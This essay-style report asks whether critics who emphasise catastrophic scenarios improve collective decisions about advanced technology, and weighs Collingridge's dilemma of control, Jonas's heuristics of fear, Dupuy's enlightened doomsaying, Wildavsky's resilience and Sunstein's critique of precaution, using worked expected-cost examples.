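# Whether critics who emphasise catastrophic scenarios improve collective decisions about advanced technology

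## Builders, critics and what it means to improve a decision

People who develop a technology tend to talk about what it will make possible, while others, many of them outsiders, talk about how it could end in disaster. Governments, companies and voters hear both and have to decide whether to allow the technology, restrict it or pay for safeguards. The question is whether the warnings of disaster help them decide better or push them into choices that do more harm than good.

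In this report, a builder is a person or organisation that develops a technology and gains when others adopt it. A critic is someone who publicly stresses the technology's dangers. The roles can overlap, as they do in AI, where company leaders have issued warnings of their own. A catastrophic scenario describes a course of events that ends in very large, hard-to-reverse harm, as opposed to harms the technology is already causing, such as fraud or job loss. A collective decision is a choice that binds or affects many people, such as a law, a treaty, a moratorium or an industry standard.

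Builders can be sincere and still give a lopsided account. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how an innovation's benefits are usually expected, concrete and quick, and go to identifiable buyers and sellers, while its harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and spread thinly over everyone. A firm hears about the benefits from its customers every day, but nobody in particular has a reason to look for a harm that will fall on the general public in twenty years. Critics volunteer to look for such harms.

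### The dilemma of control

The lopsidedness matters most when a technology is young. At that stage the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it, and by the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge called this problem the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

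*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people designed and used cars, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) lists the features he thought made it worse, including long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs, which he found in cases from nuclear power to the US space shuttle. He also distrusted the experts, who he thought leaned towards optimism because large organisations and governments commissioned their work.

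*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that companies keep deploying AI in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise a harm only after it has become significant.

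Critics who describe catastrophes are trying to provide knowledge sooner than it would otherwise come, so their warnings are speculative almost by definition. This doesn't count against them, but it makes good warnings hard to tell from bad ones when the distinction would be most useful.

The dilemma is less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new machine can do harm in familiar ways. Engineers can estimate what an unfamiliar engine will emit, and chemists already know what those gases do in the air, so regulators have often managed such risks well, though late. Risks are harder to manage when the causal mechanism is new, when the danger depends on how people respond to the innovation, or when the technology is a diffuse, loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI looks much more like these harder cases than like the engine.

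### What counts as a better decision

In the rest of this report, a decision improves when it lowers the expected total of harm and losses from precautions, judged on what people could have known at the time. The expected total is the combined loss in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up across all outcomes. A precaution is a measure that causes some loss in order to guard against a harm that nobody has shown to be coming. That loss counts even when the precaution averts nothing, as when a moratorium only delays a useful product by ten years.

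Collingridge would have rejected this measure. He held that people choosing among new technologies act in ignorance, without meaningful probabilities, so they cannot maximise expected gain. He advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy seems right to reply that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much of it to buy requires at least a rough forecast of how frequent and severe mistakes are likely to be. Rough expected costs therefore remain the best available measure, and they can take ease of correction into account, since a mistake that a government can reverse in a year does less damage than one it must live with for fifty.

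People are tempted to judge a decision by how it turned out. They may think others foolish for dismissing a warning if the disaster comes, or for paying for precautions if it doesn't. Psychologists call this outcome bias, after experiments reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of one of those experiments with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He, or in some versions his physician, decided to go ahead. Some participants then learned that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. Although the decision and the odds were the same, participants rated the choice roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations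 worse after a failure. Even those who said that outcomes should not count rated it 0.64 standard deviations worse.

Judging decisions by their outcomes also distorts the history of warnings. Suppose two governments face a threat that has a 10% chance of being real, and it never arrives. The government that spent money to guard against it looks hysterical, while the one that ignored it and got lucky looks level-headed. A single outcome is very weak evidence of which government chose well, though a long run of outcomes is good evidence of whose warnings deserve attention.

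### False alarms and missed dangers

A critic may warn or not, and the danger may be real or not, which gives four cases. The costs in the table assume that the disaster costs 100 units, that a precaution costs 2 units and prevents it completely, and that people take the precaution if and only if the critic warns.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The critic warns** | Disaster averted: cost 2 | False alarm: cost 2 |
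| **The critic is silent** | Missed danger: cost 100 | Rightly left alone: cost 0 |

Both cells in the top row cost 2 and involve no disaster, so an averted disaster and a false alarm can look the same from the outside. A warning is self-defeating if it fails to come true because people acted on it, and anyone who counts unfulfilled predictions as errors will count it against the critic. The bottom left cell can also include dangers that a critic warned about when nobody listened.

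Suppose that, given what is known so far, there is a 1% chance that the danger is real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 1 and the precaution has a certain cost of 2, so a government that wants to minimise expected cost does nothing. The precaution lowers the expected cost only when the probability is above 2%, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the disaster.

Suppose a critic warns about 80% of dangerous technologies and 20% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous, and the critic warns about 80 of them. The critic also warns about 1,980 of the 9,900 safe ones. So 80 of the 2,060 warnings are correct, and a warning raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 3.9%, which is above the threshold. Only 20 of the 7,940 technologies that draw no warning are dangerous, so the absence of a warning lowers the probability to about 0.25%. If a government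 follows this critic, precautions cost 4,120 and missed disasters cost 2,000. Together that is about 0.61 per technology, compared with 1 for doing nothing.

About 96% of this critic's warnings are false alarms, and heeding them still cuts the total by nearly two fifths. What makes the critic useful is discrimination, in the statistical sense of warning more often when the danger is real than when it is not. How much discrimination is enough? Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works this out for weather warnings, and the algebra carries over. Let *s* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the share of real dangers the critic warns about, *F* the share of unreal ones, *C* the cost of the precaution and *L* the loss from the disaster. Heeding a correct warning saves *L* − *C* and heeding a false one wastes *C*, so following the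 critic beats doing nothing when

*s* × *H* × (*L* − *C*) > (1 − *s*) × *F* × *C*.

With the numbers above, *H* must be at least 2.02 times *F*. This critic's ratio is 4. A critic who warned in 80% of real cases and 50% of unreal ones would have a ratio of only 1.6, and a government that acted on those warnings would lose about 1.21, more than if it had ignored them. The required ratio rises steeply as real dangers become rarer. If only one danger in a thousand were real, the ratio would have to be about 20, far above the first critic's 4.

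A critic who warns about everything has *H* and *F* both equal to 1, so their warning alone leaves the probability at 1%. Obeying every time would mean a loss of 2, double the loss from ignoring the critic. Such a critic can still help by offering arguments and evidence. An engineer who has opposed every proposed dam may find a real flaw in the drawings for the next one, and other engineers can check the calculation without trusting that engineer.

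Very large stakes change the arithmetic differently. If the disaster costs 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.2%, and a 1% probability justifies the precaution even before any critic has spoken. The good critic's silence would lower the probability only to 0.25%, so the precaution would still be justified. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes roughly this argument about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It treats as uncertain whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but argues that if they are, the cost of inaction now would be extremely high. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the precaution having a low cost and on the starting probability being more than a guess, both of which opponents of alarm tend to contest.

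A society that fears ruin more than steady expense also has reason to accept more false alarms from critics than would minimise expected cost. Stephenson considers a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. Giving false alarms on about 8% of safe days minimises the average total cost, while a rate of about 23% is better for limiting the cost of the worst months. But the calculation assumes many independent events, and some of the catastrophes that critics describe could happen only once.

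### From warning to better decision

So far we have assumed that people act on every warning. In practice, a warning is useful only if it is informative, people hear it, it changes a decision, and the new decision is better than the old one. The same problem arises in foreign policy. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines why policy makers accept some warnings of war and ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others.

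Losses along such a chain multiply. The Finnish Meteorological Institute (Ilmatieteen laitos, 2012) estimated the value of weather services to road traffic as a product of successive fractions, and found that users realised only 14% of the potential, worth about €36 million. More accurate forecasts alone would have added €3 million at most. The percentages come from an exploratory estimate about road weather and do not transfer to AI or nuclear power, but losses multiply in the same way there, so a critic can be right and still achieve almost nothing.

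Experts tend to underestimate how hard it is to be heard. PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) describes senior officials who receive warnings from every side, usually with a request for money, and who look for the interest behind each claim. Past false alarms may also wear listeners out. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith calculate when the boy should raise the alarm. Six villagers each lose an hour, worth $60 in total, to save three sheep worth $600 in total, so he should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%, even if up to nine cries in ten prove false. The villagers in the fable gave up on him well before that. In a simple version of the model where precautions are cheap and people comply less as warnings become more frequent, the best threshold for warning rises to about 58%. A critic who wants to be believed later may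 therefore have to keep quiet about some dangers that would justify a precaution now.

People may hear a warning too late for it to change anything. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an analysis of control over frontier AI, holds that control is meaningful only if information arrives while intervention can still alter the course. Critics therefore also face Collingridge's dilemma.

A critic can also change a decision for the worse. In the earlier example, the critic cut the expected cost from 1 to 0.61. If the precaution prevents only half of the disasters it is aimed at, the expected cost is instead 1.01, slightly more than if everyone had ignored the warnings, even though the critic is just as accurate and the government just as attentive.

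Writers on this question take four positions on alarm, and they dispute different steps between a warning and a better decision. Those who want more alarm, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who claims that scholars must sound it, think that builders already supply the good news and that people will not hear about the dangers unless somebody insists on them. Their most direct opponents often grant that people hear the alarm and change their decisions, but object that the decisions get worse. Other writers hold that talk of catastrophe serves the builders, so it changes the wrong decisions and draws attention away from present harms. Advocates of independent assessment doubt that the loudness of a warning is a good guide to the size of the danger, and would rather have someone measure the danger.

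## The case for sounding the alarm

The simplest argument for alarm is that the companies and entrepreneurs behind a technological revolution naturally praise their creations, so it falls to sociologists, philosophers and historians to explain how things can go terribly wrong. Harari (2018) makes this argument in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. He grants that technology holds many wonderful promises, but he means to highlight mainly the dangers, such as mass unemployment and digital dictatorship.

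Harari claims only that the builders already cover the benefits, not that the dangers outweigh them. If scholars gave half their pages to the benefits, the public would get half as much warning and more praise on top of what the builders already supply.

The plan works best on readers who know that the scholar has left things out. Suppose researchers have run ten studies of a new technology and three found harm. A critic who reports only bad news will mention just those three. Readers who know this will wonder how many other studies there were, but others may conclude that every study found harm. Harari discloses his slant in his introduction, but a journalist who quotes one of his warnings may not mention it.

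The builders' praise won't necessarily correct the mistake, either. People who see an advertisement about a product's speed don't learn about the seven reassuring studies. The two slanted accounts can give people a fair picture only if the same people hear both and both address the same point. Economists' models of opposed advocates add further conditions.

Harari also knows that alarm can go wrong. Writing about liberals after the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump, he says disoriented people latch on to catastrophic scenarios, like someone who mistakes a bad headache for a brain tumour. He thinks humankind can cope if people keep their fears under control. So he asks scholars to raise the alarm and the public to stay calm when they hear it.

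### A warning from a builder

Some people who build advanced technology have raised the alarm themselves. Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when he published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired* (Joy, 2000). In it, he argues that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) could lead to human extinction.

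Joy thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons for two reasons. First, their products might copy themselves, so an engineered microbe or a tiny machine could spread out of control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Second, a small group might need only knowledge to build them, while a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and protected information. Disaster could come without anyone choosing it, because each step towards it would look sensible by itself. Joy also shared Harari's view of incentives, writing that companies were developing these technologies for sale and that there was no profit in publicising the dangers.

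Joy considered defences and rejected them. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a sort of immune system to protect the planet from dangerous replicating machines, but Joy feared that it would attack the living world. The only realistic course he saw was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. Its government had realised that such weapons took enormous effort to create but hostile states or terrorists could then copy them easily.

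Joy admitted that the precedent was imperfect. Biological weapons were mostly military, while the new technologies had huge commercial uses and might cure most diseases. Inspectors would therefore have to look inside private companies on an unprecedented scale. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply from the following month, called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had studied these questions for years.

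A builder who warns about his own field is probably sincere, but that is only weak evidence that he is right. Joy designed software and processors, and he called himself a generalist on the wider questions. He changed his mind about nanotechnology after a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical. He thought the breakthrough needed for machines to assemble products molecule by molecule would quite likely come within 20 years, but it had not come by 2020. His suggestion that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 has held up much better.

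### Why Jonas put the bad forecast first

Joy asked whether a merely possible extinction was reason enough for great caution. Two decades earlier, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had argued that it was. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), he tried to work out an ethics for people who can do damage on a planetary scale.

Hans Jonas wrote in *Technology and Responsibility* that all previous ethics took the human condition as fixed and the reach of human action as short. Modern technology has effects that spread across the world, build up over time and cannot be undone, and people have become better at causing these effects than at foreseeing them.

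Jonas used the term "heuristics of fear" for his rough method of discovering what people value. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) quotes his claim that people know what they do not want much sooner than what they want, so moral philosophy should consult fears before wishes. Someone who could not define privacy may see its value by imagining a government that reads every letter. Nobody has lived through the end of civilisation, so people have to imagine that loss deliberately, and a critic who describes it in detail helps them do so.

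Imagining a catastrophe does seem to show people what they value, but a vivid description of one contains no information about how likely it is. Imagining the harm from forbidding a technology can also teach people about their values, as when a patient imagines dying of a disease that a forbidden drug would have cured. Jonas himself called fear a useful first word in the search for the good, but certainly not the last.

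He then argued that when the stakes are large enough, the bad forecast should take priority over the good one. If people wrongly believe the pessimists, they lose some benefits, which they can often get later, but wrongly believing the optimists may lose them everything, with nobody left to learn from the mistake. Since nobody can predict the effects of technology well enough to know which forecast is right, people should guard against the error they could not recover from.

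Part of the case is ordinary good sense about risk. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017), a draft written for a Cambridge workshop, describes a doctor with two drugs for a patient's moderate acne. The first will relieve the acne without curing it. The second has a 90% chance of clearing it up and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug will probably give the best result, but the doctor obviously should not prescribe it.

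The same reasoning applies when experts disagree. In a second example from Rendall, one adviser puts the chance that your house will burn down this year at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. You give the first adviser a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. Insurance costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire. If you relied only on the first adviser, the policy would be worth $50 to you and you would not buy it. Weighting both opinions makes it worth about $230, so you should buy it. Similarly, it can make sense for a government to act on a critic's warning even if it thinks the critic is probably wrong.

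Jonas went further, holding that nobody may ever stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole, however good the odds. He thought that humanity's first duty was to go on existing, because without people there would be no responsibility in the world. Fear is thus not the ultimate basis of the rule, as Franzini Tibaldeo points out. Rendall defends the rule on more practical grounds. Calculating the odds afresh for every apocalyptic gamble would be impractical, and people might come to take such gambles lightly, so a society may do better to rule them out altogether.

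Jonas also defended critics whose predictions fail. Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, quotes him as saying that people prophesy doom to avert it, and that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things did not turn out so badly. This defence is fair to critics whose warnings prevented the harm they predicted, but critics who raised false alarms can use it too. It therefore needs evidence that people acted on the warning and that their action prevented the harm.

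Some readers have accused Jonas of wanting an ecological dictatorship, since he discussed suspending democracy to save humanity. Franzini Tibaldeo answers that Jonas raised the idea as something to avoid at all costs. The accusation still points to a gap in Jonas's position, because a rule that puts survival above everything needs a further principle to determine which emergency measures are unacceptable.

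### Tiny probabilities

If a large enough disaster outweighs everything else, a remote chance of one might justify almost any sacrifice. Rendall compares this reasoning to the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who argued that people should try to believe in God because they give up little and the possible reward is infinite.

Expected-value reasoning fails when the stakes are infinite, because any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, however small the chance. Someone who ignores Pascal's argument for believing in God and goes out for a hamburger might still become a believer, so going out for the hamburger has infinite expected value too. There might also be a jealous god who punishes people for following Pascal's advice. The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar objection to extreme precaution. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough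 to count against an option, it counts against every option, including precautions. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, for example, could conceivably cause a depression, which could bring militarists to power, who could start a nuclear war.

Rendall replies that human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities matter again and a government can compare the options. Greenhouse gases warm the planet through a well-understood mechanism, while no comparable mechanism leads from emissions cuts to nuclear war. Jonas likewise wanted to prioritise only well-grounded possibilities of disaster, not fearful fantasies.

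This reply helps, but finite stakes can still be large enough to cause trouble. Joy recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so that chance meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later. If the true chance was one in a billion, the expected deaths were about two. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition, and fear does not help. Edward Teller, the physicist whose calculation had first raised the worry, said he was later able to dismiss it entirely by doing more physics.

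Rendall concludes that Jonas's rule must apply only to a few truly apocalyptic risks. Jonas applied it more widely, to nuclear reactors as well as nuclear weapons, and to anything that threatened the "essence of man". Used that widely, the rule could forbid many things that have little chance of killing everyone.

### When doing without is also dangerous

Jonas's rule compares a feared disaster with hoped-for benefits, but many real choices risk disaster either way. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy expects nanotechnology to create grave new risks. He also thinks it likely to make solar energy practical, and so to ease the energy and climate crisis that he fears most. It is therefore unclear whether a follower of Jonas should forbid it.

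Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that without it there is a 3% chance of an equally bad catastrophe that it would have prevented. Banning it raises the risk from 1% to 3%. A critic who looks only at what the technology might do will recommend the ban, following Jonas's advice to attend to the bad forecast. Sunstein (2010) uses cases like this in *Au-delà du principe de précaution* to argue against strong precaution in general. A defender of Jonas can answer that the bad forecast for a world without the technology deserves the same priority, but then the rule is no longer enough to decide the matter, and somebody has to estimate both risks.

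The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a narrower rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It uses maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Maximin would be absurd if applied everywhere, since people would never cross a road. Gardiner adopts three conditions under which the political philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable, and adds a fourth. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner's added condition is that the outcomes they consider must be realistic.

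Take a choice with invented scores for how well society does:

| | Worst realistic outcome | Best realistic outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict the technology** | 90 | 100 |
| **Allow the technology** | 0 | 105 |

If nobody can estimate the probability of the zero outcome, restricting the technology looks sensible, because it gives up at most 15 points and removes the chance of ruin. Each objection to Jonas corresponds to a change in the table. If the zero depends on a far-fetched story, it is not a realistic outcome and does not belong in the table. If restricting could also lead to zero, because the technology would have prevented some other disaster, maximin is no longer a reason to restrict. If allowing the technology could lead to 1,000, people may care a lot about the gains they would give up by restricting it.

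*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two possible justifications from decision theory for this sort of pessimism. People who cannot assign precise probabilities may reasonably decide as if the odds were against them, and people who can assign them may still reasonably give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Gardiner's first condition fits the first of these justifications.

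The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for the technologies that worried Joy. Cures for most diseases would be an enormous gain, so Gardiner's principle gives little support for abandoning all genetic engineering. It gives much more support for a narrow measure that would keep most of the benefits, such as a ban on releasing self-copying machines. Someone also has to decide which outcomes are realistic, which takes evidence about how the technology works.

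### Making people believe it

Dupuy says that people fail to act because they do not believe a catastrophe is coming, even when they know perfectly well that it is. His main example is global warming, which scientists had publicised for decades with little effect. He thinks the precautionary principle overlooks this disbelief. Under the version in the Maastricht treaty, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay measures against grave and irreversible damage, which assumes that uncertainty is what holds governments back.

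He gives two reasons for the disbelief. The first is that accepting the danger would mean giving up much of what people regard as progress, and communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. The second is that people regard the future as unreal until it arrives. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible, and that he was astonished at how easily it became real.

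Dupuy's remedy, which he calls enlightened doomsaying, is for people to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, imagine themselves living after it, and look back at the present from there. He illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Günther Anders, in which Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody takes seriously. Noah puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that many people have died. They ask when, and he answers, "Tomorrow." The dead are the people listening to him. That evening a carpenter comes to Noah's workshop and offers to help build the ark, so that the prophecy may become false.

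The story contains a paradox. Building an ark to make the prophecy false is pointless if the flood is fixed, but if the ark can make it false, the flood was never fixed and people can go back to not quite believing in it. The paradox does not arise in ordinary thinking about prevention, where a warning describes what will happen unless people act. Dupuy accepts that this view is coherent but thinks a future people can avoid does not feel real enough to make them avoid it.

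To get round this, Dupuy looks for a forecast that stays true after people have reacted to it. Economic planners in post-war France tried to produce one by describing a future attractive and credible enough that people would act to bring it about. A forecast of catastrophe seems to defeat itself, because people who believe it will prevent what it describes. Dupuy therefore adds a qualification to his forecast, which must describe a catastrophe repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent it, "barring an accident". He gives the accident a very small probability, ε. Prevention then works with probability 1 − ε, and the catastrophe remains part of the future because it may still happen by accident. If ε were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe to frighten anyone, and prevention would stop working.

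This seems unlikely to persuade the people it is meant for, because those who ignore a catastrophe they know is likely would probably also ignore a very small chance of an accident. Dupuy's claim that a fixed future motivates people better than an avoidable one is psychological, but he supports it with history and literature rather than experiments. Some people who hear that disaster is certain may reasonably decide that acting is pointless.

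The diagnosis also fits some dangers better than others. Dupuy says that there is very little uncertainty about the coming catastrophe, but he also argues that nobody can predict how ecosystems will behave near their tipping points, or how technologies will develop when small early differences grow into large ones. Both claims can be true if people know that serious trouble is coming without knowing its form or date, as with global warming. Joy's self-copying machines were a different case, because experts disagreed about whether anyone could build them. A person who ignores a disputed forecast may not be in denial, and a critic who assumes otherwise is dismissing objections without considering them.

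Dupuy would also object to judging these decisions by what people could have known at the time. He describes a man who drives home drunk and skids over a pedestrian crossing. If the man kills a child there, others will judge him far more harshly than if the crossing had been empty. Dupuy thinks humanity's gamble on technology is similar, and that only the outcome can show whether it was justified. But the man should not have driven drunk in either case. The child's death would increase his blame without giving other drivers any new reason to stay sober.

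Anders's story supports vivid warnings even without this metaphysics. Noah's earlier warnings had not moved his visitors, but hearing about their own deaths as if they had already happened does. Yet the carpenter plainly thinks people can still be saved from the flood, since that is why he has come. A critic can describe a disaster that vividly and still tell people, truthfully, that they may be able to prevent it.

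## The case that alarm makes decisions worse

Many opponents of alarm accept that a vivid warning can make people act, but they worry that frightened people will spend too much on preparing for the wrong dangers. The carpenter in Anders's story was right to help with the ark, but a man who spends all his savings on arks for floods that never come will have no money to rebuild if his house burns down.

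### Safety through trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built a theory of safety around this worry in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opens the book with the example of jogging, which raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it the rest of the time. A person who avoids the small danger therefore ends up with the larger one. He thought that most technologies bring both safety and danger, and that people learn how much of each by using them.

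Wildavsky had already made the core of the argument in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to a science magazine dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought opponents of nuclear power wanted to allow no trials without a guarantee against error. Nobody can give that guarantee for anything new, and he thought the steam engine would never have met that requirement. The rule would also stop people from learning, since first models are unreliable and engineers improve them by seeing how they fail.

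Wildavsky distinguished *anticipation*, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from *resilience*, which means coping with them after they appear. Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety* explains that anticipation works only if people know what harm is coming, how likely it is, and which remedy will stop it without making things worse. Resilience takes less foresight but requires plenty of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and good communications, that people can use against whatever dangers arise.

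Suppose a city will face one of 20 equally likely hazards, and can afford either complete defences against five of them or an emergency service that halves the damage from any of them. The defences would prevent 25% of the damage on average, and the emergency service would prevent 50%. If researchers can rule out all but eight of the hazards, defences against five of those eight would prevent 62.5% on average, making them the better choice. Critics therefore strengthen the case for prevention when they narrow the list of hazards and weaken it when they keep adding more.

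Wildavsky thought the list of imaginable dangers was endless and that modern societies spent far too much on anticipation. He also held that richer societies are safer, so any precaution that slows growth does hidden harm to health. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his book, quotes his comparison of two earthquakes of similar size. One killed few people in Los Angeles in 1971, and the other killed thousands in Managua, Nicaragua, a year later. But some of California's advantage came from anticipation, in the form of building codes written with earthquakes in mind.

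Trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it and can trace its cause. The accident at Three Mile Island met all three conditions. People took decades to learn from lead in petrol because the damage was slow and hard to trace. If one of Joy's self-copying machines escaped and destroyed the living world, nobody would survive to learn from the error. In the city example, an emergency service cannot help if the hazard destroys it too.

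Wildavsky and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that when the slightest error could cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In his letter, Wildavsky wanted to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and rely on resilience for the rest. So he and Jonas disagree more about how many technologies threaten an unrecoverable disaster than about how to treat one. Critics can also ask for smaller trials instead of none, such as growing an engineered microbe in a sealed laboratory before anyone releases it.

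### Precaution in every direction

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong precaution on logical grounds, most fully in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). In *Precautions & nature* (2008), he counts at least twenty definitions of the precautionary principle. He does not object to weak ones, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's, which calls only for cost-effective measures. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and, as he describes them in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), require regulation even if nobody can show that the activity is likely to do significant harm. Like Manson, he argues that regulation and inaction create risks too, so anyone who applied a strong version consistently would have to reject every option.

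One of his examples is the crash of TWA flight 800 off New York in 1996, which killed all 230 people on board. Many people suspected terrorism, although investigators found no evidence of a bomb or a missile. Within months the US government had adopted new airport security measures at a direct cost of about $400 million a year. The measures made flying slower and more expensive, so some travellers may have driven instead, which is much more dangerous. The measures may therefore have increased the total number of deaths. Researchers have tried to measure similar losses from nuclear phase-outs and delays in introducing new crops.

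Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that people think the strong precautionary principle tells them what to do, even though it rules out everything, because they notice only some of the risks. After a plane crash, people can easily picture another one, but few picture the extra car accidents that happen when people drive instead of fly. A critic who makes one disaster vivid may therefore determine which risk a society is cautious about.

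This is a good objection to strong precaution, but many advocates of precaution support a weaker principle. Under Gardiner's version, for example, decision-makers compare the worst realistic outcomes of all the options, including the cautious one.

Sunstein also thinks that fear distorts how people weigh the risks they notice. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that people who feel a strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and too little on how likely it is. Sunstein cites the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who found that when an outcome such as an electric shock stirs strong feelings, people respond relatively little to changes in its probability. In an experiment about arsenic in drinking water, people who had read a vivid description of the resulting cancer would pay no more to remove a risk ten times as large.

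The precaution in the first section's table was worth taking only if the chance of disaster was above 2%. Voters who feel much the same about a 1-in-10 chance and a 1-in-10,000 chance will demand the precaution in both cases. At 1 in 10,000, it would cost their government 200 times the loss the government could expect to avoid.

Sunstein qualifies this argument in ways that help the critics. He accepts that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case. He also says that people sometimes treat a real risk as if it were zero. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he recommends reminding them of cases where things went wrong, because they are then much more likely to protect themselves. The same vivid warning can make other people panic.

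### How a fear spreads

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a mistake made by individuals can spread to millions of people. They start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a danger, they make it easier for others to think of, and some of them start talking about it too.

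Some people join in the alarm because they assume so many others can't be wrong. Others have private doubts but keep quiet, or pretend to agree, because they don't want to seem callous. A newcomer can't tell who is sincere and takes everyone's apparent agreement as evidence. The remaining doubters meet fewer and fewer people who share their doubts and begin to wonder what they have missed. Kuran and Sunstein call this loss of dissent an unavailability cascade.

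A small difference in how readily one person follows others can decide whether alarm spreads through a whole group, so the number of people alarmed is very weak evidence of how dangerous something is. For example, a newspaper story might alarm one of ten neighbours who live near a waste dump. If the second neighbour will speak up after hearing one other person, the third after hearing two, and so on up to the tenth, all ten end up sounding the alarm. If the second neighbour instead needs to hear two people, the first goes on complaining alone, even though the dump is equally dangerous.

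Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old canal that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and frightening stories spread through the local press. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door to organise protests and later appeared on national television. People who questioned the evidence risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 newspapers reported that a study had found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and reviewers later rejected it.

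During the scare over chemical waste at Love Canal, the authorities relocated more than 900 families. Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites and had allocated $13.6 billion to it by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein argued in 1999 that nobody had proved the site was ever a significant risk to anyone. During the scare, the government spent far less on combating tobacco use, which was killing about 400,000 Americans a year.

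Their second example, Alar, seems less clear to me than they suggest.

Apple growers used Alar until 1989, when an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that it would cause cancer in between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children, or about one in 4,200 of those exposed. After a television programme publicised the figures, demand for apples collapsed, and the industry in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The US Environmental Protection Agency later put the risk at one in 250,000. For the same number of children, that still means about 80 to 100 cancers, or between $1.2 million and $1.6 million in Washington's losses for each one. Many parents would think preventing a cancer worth that much. However, a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people, and if so, the losses prevented no cancers.

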